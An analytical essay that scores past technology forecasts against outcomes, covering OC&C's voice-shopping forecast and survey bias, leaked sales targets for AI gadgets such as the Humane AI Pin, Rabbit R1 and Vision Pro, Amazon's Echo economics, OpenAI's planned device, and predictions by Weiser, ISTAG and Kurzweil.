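In February 2018 OC&C Strategy Consultants forecast that Americans would buy $40 billion of goods a year through smart speakers by 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2017, and that the share of US homes with a speaker would rise from 13 to 55 percent. Voicebot's *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S.* gives these figures and a separate forecast of $5 billion for the United Kingdom. Fox Business' *Voice shopping sales to reach $40B by 2022* (2018) instead reported more than $40 billion for the two countries together. OC&C's *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* (2018) supports Voicebot's breakdown, since £3.5 billion was then worth about $5 billion.

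OC&C surveyed 1,500 smart speaker owners in December 2017, and the starting figures in its forecast appear to come from a simple multiplication based on what those owners said about their own shopping. The United States had about 126 million households. If 13 percent had a speaker, 36 percent of those shopped with it, and each shopper spent $300 a year, the total would be $1.8 billion. The same calculation for the United Kingdom, with 27 million households, 10 percent ownership, 44 percent shopping and £150 each, gives £0.18 billion, which rounds to the £0.2 billion that OC&C published.

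For US voice sales to grow 22-fold while speaker ownership grew about fourfold, annual sales per speaker-owning home had to grow about fivefold, from roughly $110 to $560. The $560 that OC&C was in effect forecasting is about a third of the roughly $1,700 that Alexa owners spent on Amazon in total in 2017, according to a survey cited in Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018). If only 36 percent of speaker-owning homes shopped by voice, as in the survey, each home that did would have had to spend about $1,550 a year that way.

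In its release, OC&C explained the growth by saying that speakers would create voice shopping as people grew used to them, just as smartphones had created mobile shopping. It also noted that people mostly used their speakers for single purchases of cheap goods such as groceries, which a household buys only in limited amounts. It is hard to see where the other four-fifths of the spending would have come from unless people began to buy by voice the goods they normally compare on a screen.

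### Ownership came late

The longest record of US ownership comes from Edison Research, which surveys Americans aged 12 and over every year. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial* (2026) gives the share who own a smart speaker:

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 34% | 35% | 39% |

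The 2026 figure represents about 112 million people. Growth was fast until 2021 and then almost stopped for four years. The four-point rise in 2026 may be partly sampling noise, since Edison's sample of 2,050 people has a margin of error of at least two points either way. A month later, 35 percent of adults told Pew Research Center that they had a smart speaker (*Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker*, 2026).

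Household surveys give higher numbers. In August 2026 the research firm Parks Associates put ownership at half of US internet households, as Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported. Its figure is higher partly because it includes smart displays, which are speakers with a screen, and leaves out homes without internet access. The gap may also arise because people in the same home answer differently. Suppose 100 homes have 250 residents, and 50 of the homes have a speaker. A survey of individuals would give 50 percent if every resident of those 50 homes claimed to own the speaker, but 20 percent if only the buyer did. Edison's 39 percent lies between the two, as one would expect if some people think of the speaker as belonging to a parent or partner.

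OC&C forecast ownership by household, so its forecast cannot be fairly compared with Edison's 36 percent for early 2023. If household ownership was as far above Edison's figure then as it was in 2026, about 46 percent of homes had a speaker at the end of 2022. OC&C's 55 percent was 1.2 times that estimate, a small error for a five-year forecast and far smaller than the errors in IDC's long-range headset forecasts. Household ownership still had not reached 55 percent by mid-2026, though most of what OC&C forecast had happened.

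### Amazon's records and the surveys

In August 2018 the technology news site The Information reported figures from two people briefed on Amazon's internal data. About 50 million Alexa devices were in use, and 2 percent of their owners had bought something by voice so far that year. Of those buyers, 90 percent did not buy by voice again.

Two percent of 50 million devices gives 1 million buyers, of whom about 100,000 bought more than once. Tom's Guide's *Alexa Voice Shopping Is Way Less Popular Than We Thought* (2018) gave 100,000 as the number who had shopped by voice, which is too low by a factor of ten on this calculation. But 1 million is probably too high, because many people owned several devices. Voicebot had found an average of 1.8 per smart speaker owner. At that rate, the 50 million devices belonged to about 28 million people, of whom some 560,000 had bought something and 56,000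 had done so more than once.

Amazon disputed the report. Retail Dive quotes a spokesperson as saying that "millions of customers use Alexa to shop", and Quartz noted that Amazon gave no numbers. Amazon's statement may not conflict with the report. According to Retail Dive, 20 percent of Alexa users had asked about deals or the progress of an order. That would be several million people, and Amazon could reasonably say they use Alexa to shop even if they paid on a phone or computer.

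Surveys from the same period gave much larger shares than the leak. Voicebot's *The Information Says Alexa Struggles with Voice Commerce* (2018) compared them, drawing mainly on Edison's surveys and its own:

| What smart speaker owners reported, 2018 | Share |
|---|---|
| Researched a product | 33% |
| Used the speaker for shopping | 26% |
| Added an item to a shopping cart | 25% |
| Ordered a product they had not bought before | 17% |
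| Reordered a product they had bought before | 17% |

Other surveys reached about 35 percent. Voicebot suggested several explanations for the gap. The surveys might include purchases from before 2018, while the leak covered only part of that year. People outside the United States might shop less by voice. The leak's source might have seen data for only one category of goods.

The difference in period probably explains some of the gap, because if 90 percent of buyers never buy again, many more people will have bought at some time than in any particular year. But ownership more than doubled between the 2017 and 2018 Edison surveys, so most owners were new and most of their first purchases would have been recent. Geography explains almost nothing, since Voicebot itself estimated that the United States alone might have nearly 60 million Echo devices. The category explanation is possible only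 if The Information's sources misunderstood what they were shown.

In two of the surveys, Google Home owners were more likely than Echo owners to say they had bought something by voice, although the Echo was the device linked to Amazon's shop. If the answers measured actual purchases, one would expect the reverse. Respondents may have been describing something less than a purchase, such as asking about a product. Other evidence from 2018 also suggests that shopping was rare. When the consultancy Activate asked owners how they used their speakers, shopping did not appear in the list of uses, according to Quartz, while 38 percent checked the weather.

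Nobody can calculate exactly how far off OC&C's $40 billion forecast was, because Amazon's accounts do not separate orders placed by voice. A rough range assumes that spending stayed at $300 per shopper and that 46 percent of homes had speakers. If 36 percent of those homes shopped by voice, as OC&C's survey found, sales in 2022 would have been about $6.5 billion and the forecast six times too high. If only 2 percent did, sales would have been about $0.4 billion and the forecast more than 100 times too high. The 2 percent figure, which was leaked, covered only part of a year, so the second estimate probably overstates the error. Even a sixfold error is far larger than the error in the forecast of speaker ownership. Amazon had often discounted Echo devices in the hope of earning the money back from orders, and its devices business later lost billions of dollars.

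### Why surveys overstate

Some of the excess comes from people who say yes without much thought. Krosnick and other psychologists have found that respondents who don't want to make an effort may agree with whatever the question suggests or pick the first reasonable answer. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, built this into a model of surveys about future purchases. In their model, each person has a true level of intention and may also have an answer they would give regardless, and they report whichever is higher. For a yes-or-no question, this reduces to:

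reported share = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − q)

Some people answer yes to a survey question whatever the truth, which inflates reports of past purchases. If 2 percent of owners really bought by voice and 5 percent would say yes regardless, the survey reports 6.9 percent, more than three times the truth. If half of owners had really bought by voice, the same 5 percent would raise the result only to 52.5 percent. Careless answers therefore distort surveys of rare behavior the most, and new uses of technology are usually rare.

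Careless answers can't explain the whole gap. To turn a true 2 percent into the 26 percent that Voicebot found, about a quarter of owners would have to say yes regardless of the facts. Loose definitions probably explain much of the difference. A person who told Alexa to put batteries in the cart and paid for them later on a laptop could honestly claim to have used the speaker for shopping. Some owners may also have misremembered voice purchases on their phones as speaker purchases, since Voicebot and the software company Voysis found that more than half of voice shopping took place on phones.

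Forecasts also depend on what people expect to do. In 2018 the consultancy Capgemini reported that about 40 percent of consumers would use a voice assistant in place of a mobile app or website within three years, according to Retail Dive. In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) looked for the factors that affect how well such intentions predict purchases. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, reviewed 60 years of this research and discussed the type of product, the person's experience with the behavior and the time that passes before researchers check whether the person followed through. All three weaken a forecast of voice shopping several years ahead, because the product was new and few people had shopped by voice.

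Sun and Morwitz give three reasons why intentions and purchases differ. People report their intentions with a bias, and often exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-tech ones. Circumstances change between the survey and the purchase; for example, a price falls or someone loses a job. And people who still sincerely intend to buy a product may not do so because it is out of stock or takes too much effort to find. Sun and Morwitz found that these differences do not cancel out across a large sample, so surveying more people doesn't fix the problem.

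Other researchers are more favorable to surveys. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Demand Forecasting*, cite a review of 47 comparisons, with more than 10,000 subjects, that found a strong relationship between intentions and behavior. They also cite research by Wright and MacRae that found intentions to be unbiased forecasts of demand. A total can be unbiased because individual errors cancel out. Suppose 20 people in 100 intend to buy and half of them do, while 10 of the other 80 also buy. The survey's 20 percent is exactly right, although half of the buyers had not planned to buy.

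That balance depends on how many people buy without having planned to. Unplanned purchases are common with familiar goods, because a car breaks down or a friend recommends a phone. They are likely to be rare with an unfamiliar way of shopping, and in the same example the total would then fall toward 10 percent, making the survey's estimate nearly double the actual figure. Green and Armstrong likewise consider surveys most useful when respondents have relevant experience, and warn that errors in the answers are especially large for new products.

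Alexander (2008) compared really new products with improved versions of existing ones in three field studies. People followed through less often on plans to buy the really new products, and the difference grew with time. They also formed fewer long-term plans to buy them, which suggests that not everyone exaggerates their interest in new technology.

Another weakness of OC&C's forecast was that its respondents already had a speaker when few homes did. People aged 18 to 39 accounted for 70 percent of voice shopping but 40 percent of the population, and households earning more than $100,000 were also heavily overrepresented, according to Voicebot. Even if OC&C's respondents had reported their habits perfectly, people who bought a speaker later, often as a cheap gift or a kitchen radio, might have shopped less by voice.

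### Assistants in 2026

Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their assistants around large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, and Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on its home devices later that year. Older assistants worked best with set commands, which is a common explanation for the weak use of voice. The new ones are meant to hold a conversation and complete tasks, which removes that explanation.

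Amazon's evidence so far is about spending. According to Advanced Television, the company said in 2026 that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend over 40 percent more per order than those who don't. This doesn't show how many people use the feature or how many orders they place by voice. It also doesn't show that the assistant causes the extra spending, since keen shoppers may be more likely to use it. The 2017 survey that Quartz cited had already found a similar gap when almost nobody was buying by voice. Alexa owners spent $1,700 a year on Amazon, against $1,300 for Prime members and about $1,000 for other customers. Amazon could test the feature's effect by giving it to randomly chosen customers and comparing their total spending with everyone else's, or it could at least publish the number of repeat buyers.

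Smart speaker shipments are falling. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts a 6 percent drop in shipments of speakers and displays in 2026. A year earlier, TechInsights had expected modest growth. It attributes the decline to weak consumer spending, a lack of new hardware, competition from assistants in phones, tablets and televisions, and owners keeping their speakers for longer.

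A fall in shipments doesn't have to mean that people are using assistants less. If 100 million owners replace their speakers every four years, makers sell 25 million a year. If owners wait five years instead, sales drop to 20 million without anyone giving up a speaker. An improved assistant that runs on old hardware could lengthen that interval. Parks expects the next phase of growth to come from intelligence rather than hardware, which is compatible with TechInsights' figures if that growth is in how much people use assistants.

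Deloitte wrote in 2019 that potential demand for smart speakers could reach "many billions of units", possibly more than for smartphones, with a speaker in every room of a house, every hotel room and every hospital bed. It gave no date, so falling shipments cannot prove this forecast wrong. It also said that the world's 17.5 million hotel rooms could have smart speakers or voice control within a decade if the installations then under way continued, which can be checked in 2029.

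## Makers' own sales targets for AI pins, headsets and smart speakers

A manufacturer's sales target is a forecast backed by its own money. A company that plans to sell 100,000 devices has to hire staff, order parts and pay for servers before it knows whether anyone wants them, so one might expect it to forecast more carefully than a consultancy, which loses little if it overestimates voice shopping. Companies seldom publish these targets, so most of the evidence comes from leaks and a few public boasts.

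### The Humane AI Pin

Humane, a San Francisco startup founded by two former Apple employees, released its AI Pin in April 2024. The pin attached to clothing with a magnet, answered spoken requests and projected text onto the wearer's palm. Quartz reported that Humane marketed it as an alternative to a smartphone that could text, call and take pictures. It cost $699 plus a $24 monthly subscription.

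Humane hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year. In August 2024 The Verge obtained internal sales data. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell* summarizes the data as about 10,000 pins sold, 3,000 returned and 7,000 still with customers. From May to August, customers returned more pins than they bought.

Most of the sales seem to have come very early. Nover, in *Who wants to buy Humane?*, cites a New York Times report that Humane had sold 10,000 pins as of April, the month it began shipping them. If that is right, sales almost stopped once reviews appeared. Reviewers complained of the pin's slow and wrong answers, and Marques Brownlee, who has one of the largest audiences of any technology reviewer, called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed". Hardly anyone who ordered in advance had tried the pin, so those orders measured the appeal of Humane's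 description. The returns, which came from the people most eager to own a pin, are better evidence about the product.

Humane's target was about 10 times the number of pins it sold and 14 times the number customers kept, assuming that few people bought one after August. Quartz describes the leaked figure of 10,000 as pins and accessories together, which would make the true number of pins lower. MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024) puts total sales at about $9 million and returns at $1 million, but 3,000 returned pins at $699 each would be worth $2.1 million. Humane disputed The Verge's figures without giving its own. Even if it had sold twice as many pins as the leak showed, its target would have been five times its sales.

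In October 2024 Humane cut the price of its pin to $499 for a version without some of the accessories, according to Fortune (2025). The subscription price stayed the same, so the cost of owning a pin for a year fell by only a fifth, from $987 to $787. Returns also cost Humane more than they would have cost a phone maker. Digital Trends reported that Humane's arrangement with the mobile carrier prevented it from refurbishing a returned pin for another customer.

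The target also mattered to Humane's value. Selling 100,000 pins would have brought in about $70 million, and a full year of subscriptions up to $29 million more. Humane was seeking $1 billion from a buyer, according to Nover, and had begun talking to possible buyers a week after the bad reviews. That price was about ten times the revenue the target implied and more than 100 times the leaked revenue figure. In February 2025 HP bought Humane's assets for $116 million, about half what investors had put in, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month.

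### The Rabbit R1

The Rabbit R1 is a small handheld device with a screen, a camera and an assistant that Rabbit promised would carry out tasks in other companies' apps. Rabbit announced it in January 2024 at $199, with no compulsory subscription. The Decoder's *Rabbit's R1 AI first hardware sold out the first three batches* (2024) reports that the company had told itself it would be happy with 500 sales on launch day. It sold 10,000, an error ratio (target divided by actual sales) of 0.05. Two more batches of 10,000 sold out within three days.

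Rabbit itself disclosed its one-day target of 500 R1 sales, after beating it. It would have had no reason to mention a target of 20,000 that it had missed. The 500 may also have been the minimum needed to keep morale up. Because the target covers a single day, it is little guide to how many R1s Rabbit expected to sell in a year.

By June 2024 Rabbit had sold 130,000 R1s, and its chief executive, Jesse Lyu, claimed that use was doubling every two weeks, according to tech360.tv's *Rabbit Sells 130,000 R1 Units, Claims Early Bugs are Mostly Fixed* (2024). Three months later, 9to5Mac's *Rabbit R1 has just 5,000 active users* reported Lyu's statement that about 5,000 people used the device on a given day. If daily users had doubled every two weeks over those three months, their number would have grown about 90-fold, which would mean the R1 had only about 55 daily users in June. Lyu may have been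 measuring requests instead of people, but the growth clearly did not last.

Daily users of the Rabbit R1 equaled about 4 percent of the units sold. 9to5Google calculated 5 percent, using Rabbit's rounder figure of 100,000 sales. Some other owners probably used the R1 weekly or on trips, so fewer than 95 percent had given it up completely. The R1 sold 20 times its maker's only known sales target, which makes the launch a success by units sold, but the device then went mostly unused.

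### Apple's Vision Pro

Apple announced the Vision Pro, a $3,499 mixed-reality headset, in June 2023 and began selling it in the United States in February 2024. The press reported several plans for 2024 that are hard to reconcile.

Apple's leadership had set an internal target of 1 million Vision Pro headsets for 2024, according to TechPowerUp's *Apple Reported to be Reducing Factory Output of Vision Pro AR Headset*, which relied on the Financial Times. Fortune (2023) reported in July 2023 that Apple was preparing to make fewer than 400,000 because its manufacturers were struggling with the design. In April 2024 the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo wrote that Apple had cut shipments to between 400,000 and 450,000, against an expected 700,000 to 800,000. Road to VR's *Vision Pro Demand Fell “sharply beyond expectations”* reported that Kuo blamed weak American demand and noted that Apple had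 made the cut before the headset went on sale in other countries.

iDrop News' *Apple Reportedly Slashes Vision Pro Shipments in Half* pointed out the oddity. If Apple had already cut its plan to 400,000 in 2023, it would have had to double it and then halve it again. Kuo described the larger figure as the "market consensus", and it came from somewhere in the supply chain, so it could have been Apple's forecast or just the capacity it asked suppliers to keep ready.

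IDC later estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 Vision Pros in 2024, as the Financial Times reported.

| Reported figure for 2024 | Units | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's internal sales target | 1 million | 2.6 |
| Apple's production plan, July 2023 | under 400,000 | about 1 or less |
| Market consensus, early 2024 | 700,000–800,000 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Kuo's estimate after the cut, April 2024 | 400,000–450,000 | 1.0–1.2 |

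The ratio of 2.6 combines two errors, one about how many headsets factories could build and another about how many people would pay $3,499. If the 2023 report was right, Apple could not have sold a million headsets even if a million people had wanted one. The production plan looks accurate partly because it limited how many Apple could sell. IDC's forecast for the Vision Pro was too low, at fewer than 200,000 units, only about half of its later estimate of shipments.

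A production plan can also differ from a company's best guess for good reasons. Suppose a firm loses *a* dollars in profit for each sale it misses because it has run out of stock, and *b* dollars for each unit left unsold. The standard model of ordering under uncertainty then tells it to make enough to meet demand with this probability:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If a missed sale costs a firm $1,000 and an unsold unit costs it $500, the firm maximizes its expected profit by making enough units to have a two-thirds chance of meeting all demand. Suppose it thinks demand is equally likely to be above or below 400,000 units, with about a one-in-six chance of being more than double that and the same chance of being less than half. It should then make about 540,000 units. If demand turns out to be 400,000, the plan will be 1.35 times demand even though nobody made a mistake. For cheap devices that lose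 money on each sale, the same reasoning can push the plan below the firm's best guess. This effect could explain a modest part of the gap between Apple's target and its sales, but it cannot explain a target as far off as Humane's.

### Pendants

Three startups sold wearable recorders or companions at prices well below the AI Pin's. Friend makes a $129 pendant that listens to its wearer and comments by text message. In 2025 it spent more than $1 million on New York subway advertisements. Its founder, Avi Schiffmann, put sales at about 3,000 that autumn, which would have brought in roughly $400,000. Bee sold a $50 wristband that turned conversations into summaries and reminders, and Amazon agreed to buy the company in July 2025. Limitless sold a pendant that recorded and transcribed meetings. Meta bought Limitless in December 2025, and the pendant is no longer sold to new customers.

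Without a published target, we can't calculate an error ratio for any of these sales. The acquisitions are weak evidence about demand, because Amazon and Meta may have wanted the engineers or the software more than the product, and neither disclosed what it paid. The acquisitions also mean that two of the three products will probably never have public sales figures, since large companies rarely report sales of such small products separately.

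Meta now sells a device with some of the same functions, the *Muse Charm*, which starts at $299, takes notes, gives reminders and connects to the company's AI agent. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026), it has its own 5G connection and a touchscreen of about two inches. It is too new to have sales figures.

### Why companies set and leak targets

A manager who wants staff to work hard may set a target that the team has perhaps a one-in-five chance of reaching. Read as a forecast, that target will look far too optimistic even if the manager judged the odds perfectly. A founder raising money also has reason to aim high, because investors who back startups expect most to fail and want the successes to be enormous. Humane's target may therefore have been the sales it needed to justify its valuation. Hiring and buying inventory to match the target would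 still have been costly.

The way targets become public skews the sample further. Employees and suppliers have most reason to talk to reporters when a product is failing, and reporters then compare the target with the poor sales. Targets for products that do well usually stay private or, like Rabbit's, come out as a boast. The geometric mean of the ratios for Humane, Rabbit and Apple's internal target (10, 0.05 and 2.6) is about 1.1. This is not evidence that makers have almost no bias, because the average combines two year-long targets with one day's sales and depends entirely on which three companies' numbers became public.

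Manufacturers know all the targets they set, but outsiders see leaked figures without dates and often can't tell whether a figure was a sales goal, a factory order or the upper end of a range. The leaks are good enough to establish that a company missed its target tenfold, but an apparent miss by a factor of 1.5 or 2 could come from mistaking the figure's date or what it measured.

### Amazon's Echo and "downstream impact"

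With the Echo, Amazon's costliest forecast was about what people would do after they bought it. It sold the speaker at cost, hoping that owners would use Alexa to buy more from its shop, according to McGraw Hill's *Amazon’s Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022). The number that justified this was an internal estimate called "downstream impact". It credited a device with the money its owner would spend at Amazon after buying it. Futurism's *We worried we’ve hired 10,000 people and we’ve built a smart timer* dates the concept to 2011 and reports that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, championed it. In simplified form:

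value of a device to Amazon = price − cost + profit on the later spending it causes

The reasoning is sound for some products. Selling an e-reader at cost makes sense if its owner then buys books from the seller that they would otherwise have bought elsewhere or not at all. But it is hard to tell how much spending a device causes, since keen Amazon shoppers were probably also more likely to buy an Echo, and some of their extra spending would have happened anyway. If a household has an Echo, a Kindle and a Ring doorbell, three product teams could also each claim the same increase in its shopping.

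SmartHouse's *Amazon Has Been Losing Billions For Nearly A Decade Flogging Hardware Devices* reports that employees often cited downstream impact to defend products with low returns. Nobody could observe how much a customer would have spent without the speaker, so a team with a high estimate could keep its budget for years before anyone proved the estimate wrong. A randomized trial of the kind that could test Alexa for Shopping would have settled the question, but Amazon has not published one.

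Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households* reports that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, citing internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained. That total includes Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells as well as Echo speakers. It averages about $5 billion a year, which agrees with an earlier New York Times report, cited by McGraw Hill, that the division lost more than $5 billion in 2018. Employees claimed that Alexa alone could lose as much as $10 billion in 2022, but that figure is less certain because it was a projection by unnamed people.

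The losses alone don't refute downstream impact, because any extra shopping would normally appear in the accounts of Amazon's retail business. EMARKETER's *Amazon’s $10B Alexa gamble and a shift toward simplification* counts more than 68 million US Echo users in 2023. As a rough estimate, if those users had to make up half of the $5 billion annual loss, with other devices and other countries covering the rest, each would have had to bring in about $37 of extra profit a year. If Amazon earned 5 percent on its sales, that means about $740 a year in purchases that the person would not otherwise have made. The required amount would be higher for the years in question, when Amazon had fewer Echo users. In the 2017 survey, Alexa owners spent about $400 a year more than Prime members in general, and the speaker can have caused only part of that difference.

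Customers mostly used the Echo for free features such as alarms. "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer," a former senior employee told the Journal. Amazon's spokesperson replied that customers around the world used hundreds of millions of its devices and that there was "no greater measure of success". The Echo did very well by that measure, with SmartHouse putting sales of Alexa devices at more than 500 million by 2023. But the forecast that had justified selling the speaker at cost was not about how many devices people would use.

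Amazon's own decisions are better evidence that the estimate was too high. It cut jobs in the devices business in November 2022, and Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos in 2021, has reportedly been dropping downstream impact in favor of products with a clear path to profit (Windows Central). Amazon's advertising revenue had grown from $12.6 billion in 2019 to $31.2 billion in 2021, so it could put more advertisements on Alexa, but customers were already uneasy about recordings made in their homes (Fortune, 2022). Amazon later priced Alexa+, its rebuilt assistant, at $19.99 a month and included it free with Prime. For Prime members, the assistant still has to bring in money by making them shop more or keep their membership.

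Amazon never published the spending it assumed, so outsiders can't calculate an error ratio for this forecast. It resembles OC&C's forecast for voice shopping, which was nearly right about the number of speakers but far too high on spending. The same kind of mistake cost Amazon money for years, even though the company had its own sales data and billions of dollars at stake.

### OpenAI's device

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in May 2025 that it was buying io, a hardware startup founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company aimed to ship 100 million devices faster than any company had ever shipped 100 million of something new. Altman wanted the first to go on sale by late 2026.

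The dates have since moved, and the promises cover different milestones. Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) quotes io's promotional video from the time of the purchase, which offered only to share its work "next year". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI court filings just revealed new details on AI device* reports testimony that the device would not ship until "at least" 2026 and would not be a wearable. In July 2026, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (2026) reported a plan to unveil the device that year and release it in 2027.

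| Date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Release by late 2026 (Altman, to staff) | Almost certainly missed |
| June 2025 | No shipping before 2026 (court testimony) | Correct, but almost any launch date would fit |
| January 2026 | Unveiling in the second half of 2026 (Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer) | Open until 31 December |
| July 2026 | Release in 2027 (Bloomberg) | Open |

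OpenAI had finalized the design by July, according to Fortune (2026), but a lawsuit from Apple could still delay the release. Apple accuses OpenAI and several former Apple employees of stealing hardware trade secrets, and in October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026).

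In December, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that OpenAI's first AI device would launch in 2027, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026). It may resemble a smart speaker, shaped like a doughnut and the size of an ice hockey puck, possibly with moving parts. Its assistant, ChatGPT Dots, can read the owner's email and calendar with permission, and can shop if the owner lets it handle money. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) had put the price above $300.

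OpenAI's target of 100 million devices is unresolved and has no deadline. One possible benchmark is Apple's iPad, which reached 100 million sales in about two and a half years. If OpenAI's first device goes on sale in mid-2027, it would have to pass 100 million before the end of 2029 to beat that record. At $300 each, 100 million devices would cost buyers $30 billion. Amazon took about nine years to sell 500 million Alexa devices, an average of roughly 55 million a year, and many models were priced far below $300.

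OpenAI is working on a family of devices, so a fair test of its target should specify in advance whether the 100 million covers the first product or all of them. Altman spoke of shipping, so units sent to shops would count. The number of daily users would also be worth knowing, as the Rabbit R1 shows.

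## Dated predictions by technologists, and a bet on voice interfaces

Analysts and manufacturers forecast quantities, such as units shipped or dollars spent, while technologists have more often predicted how people would live with computers, and by what year. Scoring the technologists' predictions takes more judgment because a description can be partly right.

### Weiser's rooms full of computers

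Much of the thinking behind ambient assistants goes back to Xerox's PARC research center in California, where Mark Weiser and colleagues were building prototypes around 1990. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Weiser compared computers with electric motors. A typical factory in 1900 had one engine, which drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. A typical car in 1991 had 22 motors, and its driver never thought about them. Weiser expected computers to multiply and go unnoticed in the same way.

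PARC built its prototypes in three sizes: tabs like sticky notes, pads like sheets of paper, and boards like blackboards. An ordinary room might hold more than 100 tabs, 10 or 20 pads and one or two boards, all connected and able to detect their location. Weiser's group believed this kind of computing would become "the dominant mode of computer access" over the next twenty years, or by about 2011.

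Weiser illustrated the idea with a day in the life of an office worker named Sal. Her car shows her the traffic ahead and helps her find a parking space. She discusses a paragraph with a colleague in another office while both look at it. She identifies a woman she has forgotten by searching the attendance lists of recent meetings. People could do nearly all of this by 2011, but they did it on a phone or a laptop. Weiser had rejected that form, and compared carrying a powerful laptop to owning just one very important book. He wrote that "the pad that must be carried from place to place is a failure", and wanted pads to lie around like scrap paper and belong to nobody.

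A computer scientist and an anthropologist argued in the mid-2000s that ubiquitous computing had already arrived, and that researchers had missed it because it didn't look like the world Weiser had imagined. Their main example was Singapore, where about 92 percent of people had a mobile phone by the end of 2004. People there could summon a taxi by texting a code for their location, and since 1998 the government had charged drivers electronically for entering the business district. Yet nearly half the papers at the field's main conference from 2001 to 2004 still placed the vision in the near future, so its arrival could always be put off. The two also doubted that Weiser's seamless version could exist, because real infrastructure is always patchy and someone always has to maintain it.

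This is a good argument for studying phones but too generous an assessment of Weiser's prediction. Texting a taxi code still requires people to focus on a single device, which Weiser wanted to end. The road toll fits his vision better, since the driver pays without doing anything. If "ubiquitous computing" includes every phone, the prediction came true but added little, because plenty of people in 1991 already expected computers to get smaller and more common.

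Weiser did better with components, where there were trends to extend. He suggested that a single chip might execute a billion operations a second by the end of the 1990s, which was about right. He was too hopeful about batteries, expecting a small one to run a thin display for several days of continuous use. He was less confident about networks, writing that a mobile device would need separate connections for very short range, long range and high speed because nobody had invented one that could do all three. Phones still contain separate Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and cellular radios.

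### A business trip in 2010

In 2001 ISTAG, the European Commission's advisory group on information technology, published four stories about life in 2010. Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues compiled them in *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (2001) with the help of more than 35 experts. The group used "ambient intelligence" to mean surroundings that recognize people and respond to them. The motive was partly political. Burgelman recalls in *Slow Food, Slow Growth, Slow ICT* that European policymakers wanted a vision of their own that went beyond the American emphasis on infrastructure.

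The report says its scenarios "are not predictions", so it would be unfair to grade them as forecasts. But it suggested that the technologies might reach the market around 2010, and it judged that one scenario could come true relatively early. In that scenario Maria, a business traveler, flies to a country in the Far East to give a sales pitch. The table lists 13 functions from her trip, with a rough rating of whether an ordinary business traveler could expect each one.

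| Function in Maria's story | 2010 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One wrist device replaces her laptop and phone | No | No |
| She walks through immigration without stopping | No | At some airports, by face recognition |
| The car unlocks as she approaches and starts at a button | Yes | Yes |
| Route guidance takes account of traffic | Yes | Yes |
| The city charges her automatically for driving into the center | Yes, in a few cities | Yes, in more cities |
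| Her daughter calls her through the car's audio system | Yes | Yes |
| She makes a video call on a large screen | Yes | Yes |
| The hotel room sets itself to her preferences | Rare | Rare |
| She controls the lights by voice | Rare | Yes |
| Software adapts her presentation to local tastes | No | Yes |
| Her device blocks all but urgent messages | Partly | Yes |
| A heart monitor tells her to rest | Rare | Yes |
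| Software agents negotiate prices with hotels and car-hire firms | No | Rare |

On this count, five of the 13 functions existed in 2010 and nine exist now. Several of the five needed little foresight. Singapore's road toll, for example, was already running when the experts met. The four later successes came from products that don't appear in the story. Smart speakers brought voice-controlled lights into homes, watches took over heart monitoring, and language models can now rewrite a presentation for another country.

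Three of the four functions that are still missing or rare depend on organizations that have little reason to cooperate. Border agencies, hotel chains and car-hire firms would all have to recognize and trust the same device. The ISTAG experts saw this difficulty. They thought devices would need a common platform by 2003 or 2004, and they could not identify a convincing way to recover the cost of the networks. The annex on Maria's trip describes well-equipped airports and hotels as oases with deserts in between, which is still a fair description.

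In another of the four stories, an office worker named Dimitrios wears a device that answers calls in a copy of his voice and decides which ones deserve his attention. Voice cloning and language models have made such a device feasible. In the story, few people still carry mobile phones, because cafeterias and stations have screens that anyone can use. Weiser made the same assumption about his pads. Somebody has to buy, repair and secure a shared screen, whereas people pay for their own phones and are willing to keep private messages on them.

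Ducatel and colleagues' most cautious predictions were their most accurate. They did not expect speech recognition to work reliably in everyday surroundings by 2010, because of background noise and differences between voices.

### Kurzweil's two scorecards

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose company developed early speech-recognition software, was much bolder about speech. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation and use displays built into eyeglasses. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a forum post, quotes his predictions that in 2019 displays in glasses and contact lenses would be the primary interface to other people and the web, and that people would interact with computers mostly through gestures and spoken conversation.

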